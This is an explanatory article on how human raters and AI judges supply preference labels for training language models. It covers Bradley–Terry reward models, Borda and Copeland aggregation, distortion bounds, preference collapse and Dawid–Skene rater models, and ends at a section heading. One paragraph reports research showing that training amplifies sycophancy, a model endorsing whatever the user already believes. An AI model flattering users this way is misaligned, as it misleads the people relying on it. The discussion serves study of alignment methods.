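# Modelling differences between human raters versus replacing them with a single AI judge

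## How human raters and AI judges supply feedback to AI systems

Developers build language models, such as the ones behind chatbots, in stages. A model first learns to predict text from a large body of writing, then trains on examples of good answers, and then learns from judgments about which of two answers is better. This last stage is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers added it partly because comparing answers is easier than writing them. Most people can tell which of two replies to an awkward email is better, even if they could not have written the ideal one. Judgments of the same kind also determine how finished models score in evaluations.

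Raters, whom many papers call annotators, are the people who judge an AI system's answers. Since about 2022, developers have given a growing share of this work to AI judges, which are language models prompted or trained to score answers or pick the better of two. Raters often disagree with one another, whereas a single judge gives one fairly consistent verdict. How much this difference matters depends on why the raters disagreed and what the developer was already doing with their disagreement before using a judge.

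### One comparison, from prompt to trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, takes its running example from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries on the answers of 21 language models. One participant asked who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, answered "Jacob Zuma". OpenAI's GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, but added that political positions change and suggested checking recent sources. The participant preferred GPT-4's answer.

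Some projects show the same pair of answers to several raters. If four out of five raters pick GPT-4's answer, the developer will usually keep one pooled label, which is the majority, mean or median of the five votes. According to Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, the major public preference datasets either use a single annotator or merge several annotators' votes into one consensus label.

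Next comes the reward model, which turns labels into scores. The developer takes a pretrained language model, removes its final output layer and attaches a part that returns a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a response y. To fit those numbers to the labels, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, A) − r(x, B)]))

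Equal scores give each option a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored option a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed labels as probable as possible. Adding ten to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the gaps.

If the developer keeps the five votes as separate comparisons, the best-fitting gap for this pair taken alone is ln 4, about 1.39, which reproduces the 80% who chose GPT-4's answer. If the developer pools the votes into a single majority label, the data for this pair contain no dissent, and the best-fitting gap would grow without limit if the rest of the training data and the limits of the model did not constrain it.

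Finally, the developer trains the policy, which is the language model viewed as a probability distribution over responses. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of high-scoring responses while penalizing drift from the model's starting point. At the optimum, the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times exp(r/τ), where τ sets the strength of the penalty. With the earlier gap of 1.39 and τ = 1, training multiplies the odds of GPT-4's answer over the other by four. With τ = 0.1, it multiplies them by four to the tenth power, or about a million, so the model practically always gives the answer that won the vote four to one. Real training only approximates this optimum, but it shifts the odds in the same direction. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Its derivation starts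 from the same formulas, so it makes the same assumption about raters.

The score r depends on the prompt and the response but not on who is judging. Liu and colleagues point out that the model therefore treats all annotators as sharing one preference mechanism. Under this model, the fifth rater ranks the two answers exactly as the other four do and picked the less likely one by chance. A common repair gives each rater a reliability number that multiplies the gap between the two scores, so that unreliable raters choose almost at random. Everyone still shares the same r, though, so the repair can represent a careless rater but not one with different tastes. The question of what a single score measures when tastes differ is close to voting theory.

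### Three reasons for a split vote

The fifth rater may have clicked the wrong button, which Xu and colleagues class as annotation error, along with sloppiness, misunderstood instructions and faulty interfaces. Better training and clearer guidelines reduce these errors. Adding raters also helps if their errors are independent, because independent errors tend to cancel out.

Raters can also disagree because the question is ambiguous. Researchers at Anthropic asked crowdworkers to choose the more harmless of two responses to dangerous requests. A curt refusal is harmless, and so is a reply that explains what is wrong with the request. The instructions didn't specify which to prefer, so two careful people with the same values could choose differently, and adding more raters would not have fixed the ambiguity. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) later judged that the wording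 had probably produced a lot of data favouring evasive answers. For new tests, they told raters to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses, and the measured gap in harmlessness between two kinds of model was much smaller than before. They attributed this to the instructions, though they had also switched to a different supplier of crowdworkers.

The remaining source of disagreement is different preferences. In a version of the South African example where both answers are right, one answer is just the name "Cyril Ramaphosa" and the other adds advice to check recent sources. Someone who wants a quick fact picks the bare name, while someone who has been misled by out-of-date information picks the longer answer. Neither has misread anything, and each would probably make the same choice next month. Lasting differences like this are called rater heterogeneity, which also includes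 lasting differences in how people use a scale, as when one person's 4 out of 5 is another's 3. When raters differ in these ways, adding more of them only measures the split more precisely.

Xu and colleagues cite an analysis of two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which more than 30% of examples contained disagreement and pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. The exact share is debatable because, as the paper concedes, error is hard to distinguish from legitimate variation in practice. A four-to-one vote, for example, could result from either. Telling them apart requires seeing how the same people voted across many items, and pooling their votes into a single label discards that record.

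### How AI judges came in

Bai and colleagues introduced the term "RL from AI feedback", or RLAIF, in December 2022 for their method of training a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. In the first stage, a model answered hostile prompts, criticised its answers against a written principle and revised them, and the researchers trained on the revisions. In the second stage, a model replaced the human rater. It received a conversation, two candidate responses marked (A) and (B), and a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. One principle was to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely ...". The researchers used the probabilities the model gave to "A" and "B" as the label.

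This produced 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness. The team mixed them with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, trained one preference model (their name for a reward model) on the mixture, and ran reinforcement learning as usual. Crowdworkers found the resulting assistants more harmless than ones trained on human harm labels. When the researchers let the judging model reason in writing before answering, its probabilities came out close to 0 or 1. Training on these probabilities pushed the assistant towards extreme responses, so the researchers limited every label to between 40% and 60%. The near-certainty came from the way the model produced its answers, and it is a poor measure of how far a group of people would have agreed.

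*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) tested AI labels against human ones on equal terms, which Constitutional AI had not done. The Google team trained one set of policies on human preferences and another on preferences from PaLM 2, a Google language model, then asked human evaluators to compare the results. The evaluators preferred the AI-feedback policy to the human-feedback policy 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on helpful dialogue, neither of which differs statistically from an even split. On harmless dialogue, they rated 88% of the AI-feedback policy's responses harmless, against 76% for the human-feedback policy. The team also tried a version without a reward model, in which the judge rates each response from 1 to 10 during training. The average rating, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each number, serves directly as the reward.

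On these tasks, then, AI labels were good enough for the average evaluator. However, an even split doesn't show what individual evaluators preferred. Everyone could have been indifferent, or half could have reliably preferred one policy and half the other. When Lee and colleagues measured how often the judge agreed with human labels on summaries, they kept only the examples where the human rater had been highly confident. That is a sensible way to tune a prompt, but it also removes many of the cases where people would be most likely to disagree.

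### How much developers now rely on judges, and why

In published evaluations the shift is large and recent. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, analysed 3,334 papers on text generation from four major conferences between 2020 and 2025. Fewer than 1% used an AI judge before 2023. In 2025, 46% did, while the share with human evaluation had slipped from 51% to 43%. Only 16% of the 2025 papers explicitly checked the judge against people. A separate count points the same way. In the figures of Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, 192 of 289 papers on long-form generation at the 2023 ACL conference included human evaluation, or 66%. Two years later it was 351 of 806, or 44%. (Both teams used language models to sort the papers, and had people check samples.)

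The use of AI feedback in training is harder to count, because the largest developers publish little about where their preference data come from. What they and others do publish suggests that it is routine. When Anthropic announced a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, it wrote that Claude uses the document to construct training data, including "rankings of possible responses". *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a reward model whose developers gave language models almost the same labelling guideline as their human annotators. For *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a large open model scored responses, and researchers then trained on the resulting preferences with the ordinary Bradley–Terry objective, without having to change anything downstream.

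A newer variant uses rubrics, which are checklists for a single prompt, with items such as "includes exactly five distinct artifacts". In the experiments of *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026), one model writes the rubric, another decides which items a response satisfies, and the result becomes the training reward. The paper warns that training can amplify even small systematic biases in such scoring.

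In *Lecture 7* of a 2026 course on training methods, the researcher Nathan Lambert says that AI feedback has become the default, but that leading labs still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Some recent methods send the hard comparisons to people and most of the rest to a model.

Cost is the most obvious reason to switch from human raters to AI judges. Lambert estimates that a human preference costs roughly $1 to more than $10 per prompt, and an AI preference less than a cent. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labelling was more than ten times cheaper at 2023 prices. Speed is another reason, especially when a developer changes its objective. Bai and colleagues listed this among their motives, because a new objective requires collecting new human labels, while a developer using an AI judge can edit the principles and rerun the labelling.

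An AI judge with fixed settings will mostly repeat its earlier verdict on the same pair of responses, while a new panel of five people may split differently from the last one. This repeatability is useful to anyone trying to detect a small difference between two versions of a model. But judges can be sensitive to details that should not matter. Lee and colleagues found that the order of the two responses affected the judge's choice, so they ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

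Lambert reports a rule of thumb that human preference data are high-noise and low-bias, while AI preference data are low-noise and high-bias. This is a fair summary if the variation among people is mostly noise. But if error explains only a minority of disagreements, as the figures from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 suggest, some of the "noise" that an AI judge removes is information about what different people want. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, raise this worry about hate speech labelling, where judges tend to agree with one another more than people do. They draw on measurement theory, in which repeatable results are evidence that a method is reliable (gives stable results) but not that it is valid (measures what it should).

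### Pooling people and replacing people

Two steps can remove disagreement from this process, and discussions of AI judges often confuse them. In pooling, a developer collects judgments from many people and reduces them to one label or score. In replacement, a developer asks a model instead of people. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, replacement substitutes an AI proxy for the human probability of preferring one response to another and changes nothing else.

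Human ratings can be pooled without an AI judge. HelpSteer2 originally included only the mean of five raters' scores. Ordinary RLHF also pools feedback by fitting a single reward model to everyone's comparisons; as Bai and colleagues write, it "distills human preferences into a single preference model". Their system pools many crowdworkers' judgments to label helpfulness, but uses an AI judge instead of crowdworkers to label harmlessness. Drawing on 16 principles made the AI judge's labels more robust, but a small research team chose the principles, by its own account in a fairly ad hoc way, so their variety does not reflect that of a population of raters.

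Pooling human ratings and replacing the raters with an AI judge are separate steps, which affects how to read almost any claim that a judge "agrees with humans". If the judge is compared with a majority label, the human votes were pooled before the judge was involved. When one of five raters dissents, the majority label omits that dissent, and a judge that matched the label perfectly would omit it too. The judge would not have caused the omission, but the match would not show that it can stand in for all five raters. Testing that requires comparing the judge's measured behaviour with the individual votes.

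A developer can undo the pooling of human ratings if the individual ratings were kept. HelpSteer2, for example, later released the individual annotations behind its averages, so anyone can now study which annotators disagreed with each other. But when an AI judge labels a comparison that no person has seen, there are no human annotations to release.

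## Theory: what a single score learns from people who disagree

A developer who fits one score to comparisons from people with different tastes is in effect combining votes, usually without having chosen the voting rule. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) showed that the rule is Borda count, which ranks each option by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others. Given unlimited data, a Bradley–Terry reward model scores one response above another exactly when the first has the higher Borda count.

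The theorem covers more than differences in taste. Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but never reaches the reward model. This includes the rater's identity and, when a developer mixes labels for helpfulness with labels for harmlessness, which of the two the rater was judging. The researchers trained reward models on Anthropic's public data of this kind and tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The model trained only on harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer higher for 4% of the jailbreaks, compared with 25% for the model trained on both kinds of label.

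### Why the fitted scores follow Borda count

A survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, contains a short proof. The fit is complete when no small change to any score would make the observed labels more probable. For a response y, that condition works out to:

average over z of 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(y) − r(z)])) = average over z of P(y preferred to z)

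Here z runs over the candidate responses, and a comparison of y with itself counts as a tie. The right-hand side is y's Borda count. The left-hand side is the average win rate that the fitted scores predict for y. It is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so a response with a higher Borda count always has a higher score.

Halpern and colleagues trace the identity to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it. Zermelo, Bradley and Terry all assumed that one set of scores had generated the comparisons. The identity matters more when that assumption fails, because the fit then cannot reproduce every win rate.

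A small example has three answers to one prompt. Of the raters, 60% rank them x, y, z and 40% rank them y, z, x. Answer x beats y by 60 to 40 and beats z by the same margin, so it would win any head-to-head vote. Everyone prefers y to z, however. The Borda counts are:

- x: (0.6 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.6
- y: (0.4 + 1.0) / 2 = 0.7
- z: (0.4 + 0) / 2 = 0.2

So y gets the highest score. Solving the equations gives y a score about 0.31 higher than x's, which implies that 58% of people prefer y to x, but only 40% do.

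This outcome isn't obviously bad, since nobody ranks y last, while 40% of raters rank x last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable compromises over answers that a narrow majority likes best. The usual complaint is that it also favours bland answers over distinctive ones.

It is harder to defend how much the result depends on z, which has no chance of winning. If developers draw the pairs at random from a pool of candidate answers, y wins only when z makes up more than a fifth of the pool. Below that, x wins, although nobody's preferences have changed. Language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so each answer's share of the pool can be an accident of sampling. One repair that Halpern and colleagues describe is to give less weight to responses with many near-duplicates, but someone then has to decide how similar two responses must be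 to count as duplicates.

Pooling votes before fitting changes the winner too. If several raters vote on each pair and the developer keeps only the majority label, x beats both y and z, and y beats z. Scores fitted to these labels follow a different rule, Copeland's, which counts how many head-to-head votes each option wins, so x now ranks first. In this example, pooling decides which answer the model learns to give, though the developer may think of it as cleaning the data.

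The proof also lets every response take any score, whereas a real reward model computes all its scores from shared parameters. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that, when the score is a linear function of fixed features, a fit can rank one response below another even though every rater prefers the first, which Borda count can never do. The theorem is best read as describing what reward modelling aims at when data and model capacity are plentiful.

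### Comparisons do not record how much people care

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate a second problem with an imaginary chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they like answers that mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and would rather read about something else, so training teaches the chatbot to leave the grant out.

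For example, suppose 80% of users gain 0.1 units of utility from an answer that omits the grant and nothing from one that includes it. The other 20% gain 1.0 from the answer that includes it and nothing from the one that omits it. If everyone picks the answer they prefer, the answer that omits the grant wins 80% of comparisons. But its average utility is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, while the other answer's is 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.2, two and a half times as high.

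A cleverer way of counting the votes would not help. If the majority's gain from omission were 1.0 instead of 0.1, omission would be the better policy by 0.8 to 0.2, yet every comparison would come out the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no deterministic method, even with unlimited comparisons of this kind, always ranks responses by their average utility.

They also show that, under mild conditions, the fitted scores do rank responses by average utility if people's departures from that average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. Random error fits this description fairly well, but the Pell Grant case fits it poorly because one group cares a great deal about one kind of answer.

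Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that Borda count replaces intensity of preference with percentiles. A response's Borda count equals the average, across people, of its percentile among all the responses each person could have compared. Information that decides whether a student can afford college therefore counts for no more than any other favourite answer. One advantage is that someone with extreme preferences can't dominate the result, and they warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Percentiles also avoid assuming, as averaging utilities does, that one person's 1.0 and another person's 0.1 are on the same scale.

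### Raters can gain by misreporting

Voting theorists have long known that Borda count can reward dishonest voters. In the three-answer example, x loses to y even though 60% of raters like x best. Those raters already choose x in every comparison that includes it, but they can also help x by pretending to prefer z to y. If a little over a third of them (about a fifth of all raters) do this, y's Borda count falls below 0.6 and x wins. Raters who want to influence a reward model have the same incentive.

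Even methods designed for diverse raters can sometimes reward a rater for misreporting their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows this for two methods, one that aims for the highest average utility across raters and one that aims for the best outcome for the worst-off rater. Neither is therefore strategyproof. For the first method, the paper constructs a case in which one rater, who disagrees strongly with everyone else, feigns a strong preference about a feature that no rater actually cares about. The trained policy can then be almost arbitrarily bad for the group.

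Guaranteeing honesty can also greatly reduce the raters' average utility. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, which shows that if voters can never gain by lying, the voting rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. It follows that, in the worst case, a fully strategyproof training method with k raters delivers at most 1/k of the best achievable average utility. With extra assumptions about the available policies, they make training approximately strategyproof by taking the median of the raters' estimated reward parameters, so that no one rater can shift the result very far.

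How often raters do this is unclear. A crowdworker paid per comparison has little reason to care what a chatbot later says about tax policy. Users whose feedback goes into training may have more reason to care, particularly if they organise. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) lists robustness to strategic manipulation among the field's unsolved problems. An AI judge takes this kind of influence away from raters and gives much of it to whoever writes the judge's instructions.

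### Distortion: how much average utility a method can lose

The people in these examples always choose the answer they like better. Real people are less consistent, and their inconsistency is evidence of how much they care about the choice. Someone who barely cares which answer they get will often pick the one they like slightly less, while someone with a lot at stake rarely will.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) builds on this idea with a separate Bradley–Terry model for each person. Each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response, and prefers A to B with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−β[u(A) − u(B)])). β measures how consistently people choose the response with the higher utility. If one response has utility 1 and the other has utility 0, a person picks the better one 73% of the time when β is 1, and 99.3% of the time when β is 5.

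When people choose more consistently (a higher β), their choices reveal less about how much they care. In the Pell Grant case, inclusion, the better policy, wins 53% of comparisons at β = 1. The two answers nearly tie at β = 5. At β = 10, omission wins 58%, and its share approaches 80% as β grows further.

Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method delivers. A distortion of 1 means the method always achieves the best average utility, and a distortion of 2 means it loses half of that utility in the worst case.

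Some loss is unavoidable. Gölz and colleagues prove that, with one comparison per person and many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

which is close to β/2 once β is large. For β = 5 it comes to 2.53. The Pell Grant numbers show where this comes from. Imagine one answer that mentions the grant and a great many that don't. With β = 5, every comparison between any two of these answers is very nearly a coin toss, so nothing in the data picks out the one that mentions the grant. A method can only guess. It will almost always deliver an average utility of 0.08 when 0.2 was available, which is a loss by a factor of 2.5.

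Several comparisons from the same person could help because, unlike a single comparison, they can show a pattern that might reveal which type of person is answering. When each person gives several comparisons, the proof therefore covers only some methods, including standard RLHF.

The main alternative that Gölz and colleagues analyse is Nash learning from human feedback, which uses no score. It looks for a policy whose responses people would prefer at least half the time to those of any rival policy. If one response beats every other head to head, the Nash policy always gives it. If a majority prefers x to y, another prefers y to z and another prefers z to x, the policy gives each of them some of the time.

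Both methods can run with or without a limit on how far the policy may drift from the reference model, the model that training started from. The table gives the bounds, including a later improvement from *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026).

| Method | No limit on drift | Drift limited |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | At least about β for large β. At most of order β² in Gölz and colleagues, and of order β in Alipour and Goyal | Can grow exponentially in β, or without any bound if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently |
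| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| Best possible with one comparison per person | About β/2 | About β/2 |

Nash learning does well because the policies it has to match include the one with the highest average utility. If people prefer its responses to that policy's at least half the time, its average utility can't be too far below that policy's. Converting a win rate into a bound on utility weakens the guarantee by a factor of roughly β/2. The proof for Nash learning does this once, while the original proof for Borda count does it twice, which is why the Borda bound contains β². Alipour and Goyal cut the upper bound to β × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β), which improves on the older one when β is above roughly 4.

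The same upper bound provably holds for Copeland's rule, the one that majority-pooled labels lead to. This is a point in favour of pooling, because discarding the size of each majority can change the winner but doesn't change the worst-case guarantee for average utility, at least without a drift limit.

When there are only two responses and no limit on drift, every method in the table follows the majority. With β = 10, they all leave the grant out. The table therefore doesn't show that Nash learning solves the Pell Grant problem.

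### Is standard training exponentially bad?

The exponential bound is the most alarming in the table, and comes from a particular construction. A version with β = 10 has three answers, a, b and c. Nearly everyone gives c a utility of 1, a a utility of 0.1 and b a utility of 0. Two people in 10,000 give b a utility of 1 and the others 0. Both a and b almost always lose to c, but b beats c slightly more often, about 245 times in a million compared with 223 for a, because the few people who prefer b choose it almost every time.

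If nearly all the comparisons involving a or b are against c, b ends up with a higher fitted score than a. This does no harm as long as the policy can answer c. But if the reference model hardly ever produces c, the drift limit keeps the policy from answering c, and training moves it towards b instead of a. The average utility of a is about 0.1, which is 500 times that of b (0.0002).

For this to happen, c has to appear more than 10,000 times as often as a and b together in the comparison data but be almost absent from the model's own output. A 2026 reply by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited: RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner*, argues that this mismatch is the real cause of the distortion. Haghtalab is an author of both papers.

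The reply analyses RLHF with rewards clipped to a set range. In a regime it calls representative, distortion is of order βB, ignoring logarithmic factors. B bounds the logarithm of the ratio between how often a response appears in the comparison data and how often the reference model produces it. When the two distributions are the same, distortion is of order β, which is the best possible up to a constant. Gölz and colleagues had explicitly left that case open, so the two papers are consistent, and the later one mostly narrows the earlier one's conclusion.

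The reply makes a good case that disagreement among users does not by itself cause the exponential loss, but how reassuring that is depends on the data. In textbook RLHF, the reference model writes both responses that raters compare, and the mismatch is small. A developer who trains on a public dataset such as PRISM, which has answers from 21 different models, can't assume the mismatch is small. The "decent" guarantee also still weakens in proportion to β.

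The same mathematics applies to leaderboards that rank language models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to users' votes. Gölz and colleagues discuss one such leaderboard, Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two anonymous models. In the worst case, the top-ranked model could serve the average user about β times worse than another model on the list.

All these guarantees concern the average user and compare each method with the best single policy for everybody. If half the population has utilities of 1 and 0 for two responses and the other half has 0 and 1, any policy that treats everyone the same achieves an average of 0.5, while one that can tell the two halves apart can achieve 1. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives a method that meets the best possible bound for every group on a list at once, even when the groups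 overlap. The method requires each user's group memberships, both in training and afterwards.

They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, simulating one comparison per person and using held-out ratings to measure utility. Distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. Rating four coffees is very different from judging open-ended conversation, but the 1.28 result also shows that worst-case bounds can be much higher than the distortion found in typical data.

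### How optimisation turns a majority into near-unanimity

Even a reward model that records a disagreement accurately may not save the minority. Take two answers that split raters 60 to 40. The fitted gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405, which reproduces the split exactly. Policy training then multiplies the odds of the majority answer by exp(0.405/τ), where τ is the strength of the drift penalty, usually called the KL coefficient. (Many papers call this coefficient β, but it has nothing to do with the β that measures how consistently people choose.)

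If the reference model gives both answers equally often and τ is 1, the trained policy gives the majority answer 60% of the time. If τ is 0.1, the odds become 58 to 1, and the policy gives the majority answer 98% of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) puts the usual range of τ at 0.01 to 0.1. At 0.01, even a 51/49 split becomes 98/2.

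Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, named the extreme version "preference collapse". They stress that it happens even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly, so better reward modelling won't prevent it. The penalty for drift pulls the policy back towards whatever the reference model favoured, which need not be a fair split. If the reference model gave the minority answer 58 times as often as the majority one, the two effects would roughly cancel at τ = 0.1, but the resulting balance would not reflect what raters want.

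Both groups propose changing the penalty so that it rewards variety directly. Xiao and colleagues tested this on two small models and reduced the mismatch between the policy and the reward model's preferences by 29% and 41%. Slocum and colleagues divide the penalty into two parts, one for variety and one for closeness to the reference model. A suitable setting makes the policy reproduce the raters' split, apart from the reference model's influence. In practice, quality dropped before they reached that setting, and an intermediate one worked best. One reason they suggest is that some of the disagreement in their training data is error, and overweighting the majority filters it out.

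The main argument for amplification is that it can make a model more accurate than its raters. If 60% of raters spot the correct answer to a factual question, a model that gives it 98% of the time is better than one that gives it 60% of the time. There is also a case for amplification on matters of taste. If 60% of users prefer one of two answers, always giving that answer satisfies 60% of them, while reproducing the split at random satisfies only 52% on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), because the model doesn't know who is asking. Proportional output makes more sense when one person sees many answers, or when people rely on a model to learn what views exist.

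The arithmetic is the same whether the majority is right, merely larger, or biased. Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user already believes, is an example of such a bias. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benade and Procaccia, 2026) shows that, to first order, training pushes the model towards endorsing the user's belief if responses that endorse it score higher on average than those that don't. A slight preference for being agreed with, shared among raters, can therefore become a much stronger habit in the model.

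### What a deterministic judge adds

Now suppose an AI judge replaces the raters and always gives the same verdict on the same pair. If its verdict matches the 60%, every label favours the majority answer, so the split changes from 60/40 to 100/0 before any fitting begins. The best-fitting gap for this pair alone then goes from 0.405 to infinity, as it does with a pooled majority label. If the verdict matches the 40%, the gap is infinite in the other direction.

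When the judge agrees with the majority, replacing human labels with the judge's hardly changes the policy's behaviour at τ = 0.1. The policy gives the majority answer almost always, compared with 98% of the time under human labels. The more important difference is that the developer loses the information needed to restore the minority answer. With human labels, the gap of 0.405 depends on how many people disagreed, so the developer can raise τ or reward variety to bring the minority answer back in roughly the right proportion. The judge's labels would be the same whether people had split 51/49 or 99/1, so raising τ would make the policy more varied everywhere, including on questions where nearly everyone agrees.

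Majority-pooled human labels have the same defect. In the three-answer example, x wins whether the labels come from the majority or from a judge that always matches it. A judge with its own fixed ranking is like the only voter in an election, so the fitted scores reproduce its ranking.

Developers can soften the labels by using the probabilities a judge assigns to each option instead of its final verdict. Experiments are needed to show whether those probabilities resemble the way people split. Constitutional AI shows why soft labels alone are not enough. It kept every label between 40% and 60%, so a nearly certain judge produces a label of 60% and a fitted gap of 0.405, the same as if four raters in ten had dissented. The gap would be the same for every pair on which the judge was that certain, however people would have voted.

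A judge might still do better than a vote in the Pell Grant case. A developer could instruct it to consider how much each kind of student stands to gain, and it might then favour the answer that mentions the grant, even though 80% of users would vote against that answer. Ordinary comparisons couldn't show whether the judge was right, because they come out the same whether the majority gains 0.1 or 1.0 from the omission. Checking would require another measurement, such as asking students how much the information mattered to them.

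## Latent-class models: separating rater error from rater types

A developer who has kept the individual votes can try to work out which dissenting votes were mistakes and which came from people with different preferences. The usual tool is a latent-class model, which infers an unobserved category from the pattern of labels. That category can be the item's one true label, which raters report with varying accuracy, or the rater's type, with each type having its own preferences. The two kinds of model are easy to confuse because they are fitted in nearly the same way, but the same dissenting vote can count as an error under the first and an honest preference under the second.

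### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Different raters record many facts in medical records differently, often with no way to check which answer is right. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each rater's error rates without knowing the right answers. The model gives each rater a confusion matrix, a table of how often the rater gives each label for each possible true label. It assumes that raters make errors independently of one another once the true label is fixed.

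If the accuracies were known, finding the label would only take multiplication. Suppose a rater who is right 90% of the time says yes, and two raters who are right 60% of the time say no. With even odds beforehand, the probabilities of seeing these votes are:

- if the true label is yes: 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144
- if the true label is no: 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036

The probability of yes is therefore 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.8, although the raters voted two to one for no. In effect, each vote has a weight of ln(a / (1 − a)), where a is the rater's accuracy, which is 2.20 for the good rater and 0.41 for each of the others.

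Because the raters' accuracies are unknown, Dawid and Skene used expectation-maximisation (EM), a method they called "slow but sure". It starts from a rough guess at the probability of each label, such as the vote shares, and estimates each rater's confusion matrix as if that guess were right. Uncertain items give partial credit, so if the probability of yes is 0.8, the rater who said yes gets 0.8 of a correct answer and the two who said no get 0.2 each. EM then uses the matrices to recompute the probability of each label, as in the example, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

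It may seem odd that accuracy can be estimated with no answer key. The information comes from how often raters agree. Take yes/no questions and raters who are equally accurate on both kinds of item. For any two of them,

2 × (agreement rate) − 1 = (2a₁ − 1) × (2a₂ − 1)

In the example, the good rater agrees with each weak one 58% of the time, and the weak ones agree with each other 52% of the time. Three raters give three such equations in three unknowns, and the solution is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. (Accuracies of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4 fit equally well, so one has to assume that raters are mostly better than chance.)

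Estimating a full confusion matrix for each rater takes a lot of data. On a five-point scale, each matrix has 20 free parameters, and *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) warns that the full model often overfits small datasets. Simpler versions estimate a single accuracy per rater. MACE, a popular variant, instead estimates how often each rater is "spamming", or answering without regard to the item.

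### A consistent minority looks inaccurate

All of this works well if the questions have right answers. Now suppose the raters are judging whether jokes are offensive. A fifth of them belong to a group that sees 30% of the jokes differently from everyone else, and nobody makes a mistake. The estimated "truth" follows the larger group, so a careful member of the smaller group gets an accuracy of 0.7. A member of the larger group who answered at random on 60% of the jokes would get the same accuracy (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7). The usual quality score, which *CROWDLAB* (2022) describes as the average of the rater's chances of giving the right label, would be the same for both, so a company that dropped everyone below 0.75 would drop them both.

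If the smaller group differed on 70% of the jokes, its members would have an estimated accuracy of 0.3 and a negative weight, ln(0.3/0.7). In Dawid and Skene's model, a yes from them would then count as evidence for no.

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, simulated a population like this, with 150 raters split 80/20, 500 items and five labels per item. Majority vote, Dawid and Skene's model, MACE and two other models all recovered the majority's labels, but they missed more of the minority's as the two groups disagreed about more items. Some of that is inevitable, because a method that returns one label per item can't match two groups that disagree. It is more worrying that MACE's estimates of how careful each rater was had an average correlation of 0.58 with the truth, compared with 0.81 for a model that allowed for groups. A developer using MACE could easily mistake careful raters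 who disagreed for poor ones.

NUTMEG, the model that allowed for groups, estimates one true label per item for each group. It requires each rater's group as an input, and enough raters from each group. When the minority made up 30% of raters, five labels per item were enough to recover 92% of its views. When it made up 10%, even 15 labels per item recovered less than 92%. On real ratings of politeness, classifiers trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted each demographic group's ratings better than classifiers trained on pooled or raw labels. On ratings of offensiveness, the choice of method made no significant difference. Ivey and colleagues suggest that demographic groups didn't differ systematically on that task, and that people disagreed for other reasons, such as different views on whether vulgar language makes an encouraging remark offensive.

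### Several answer keys: cultural consensus theory

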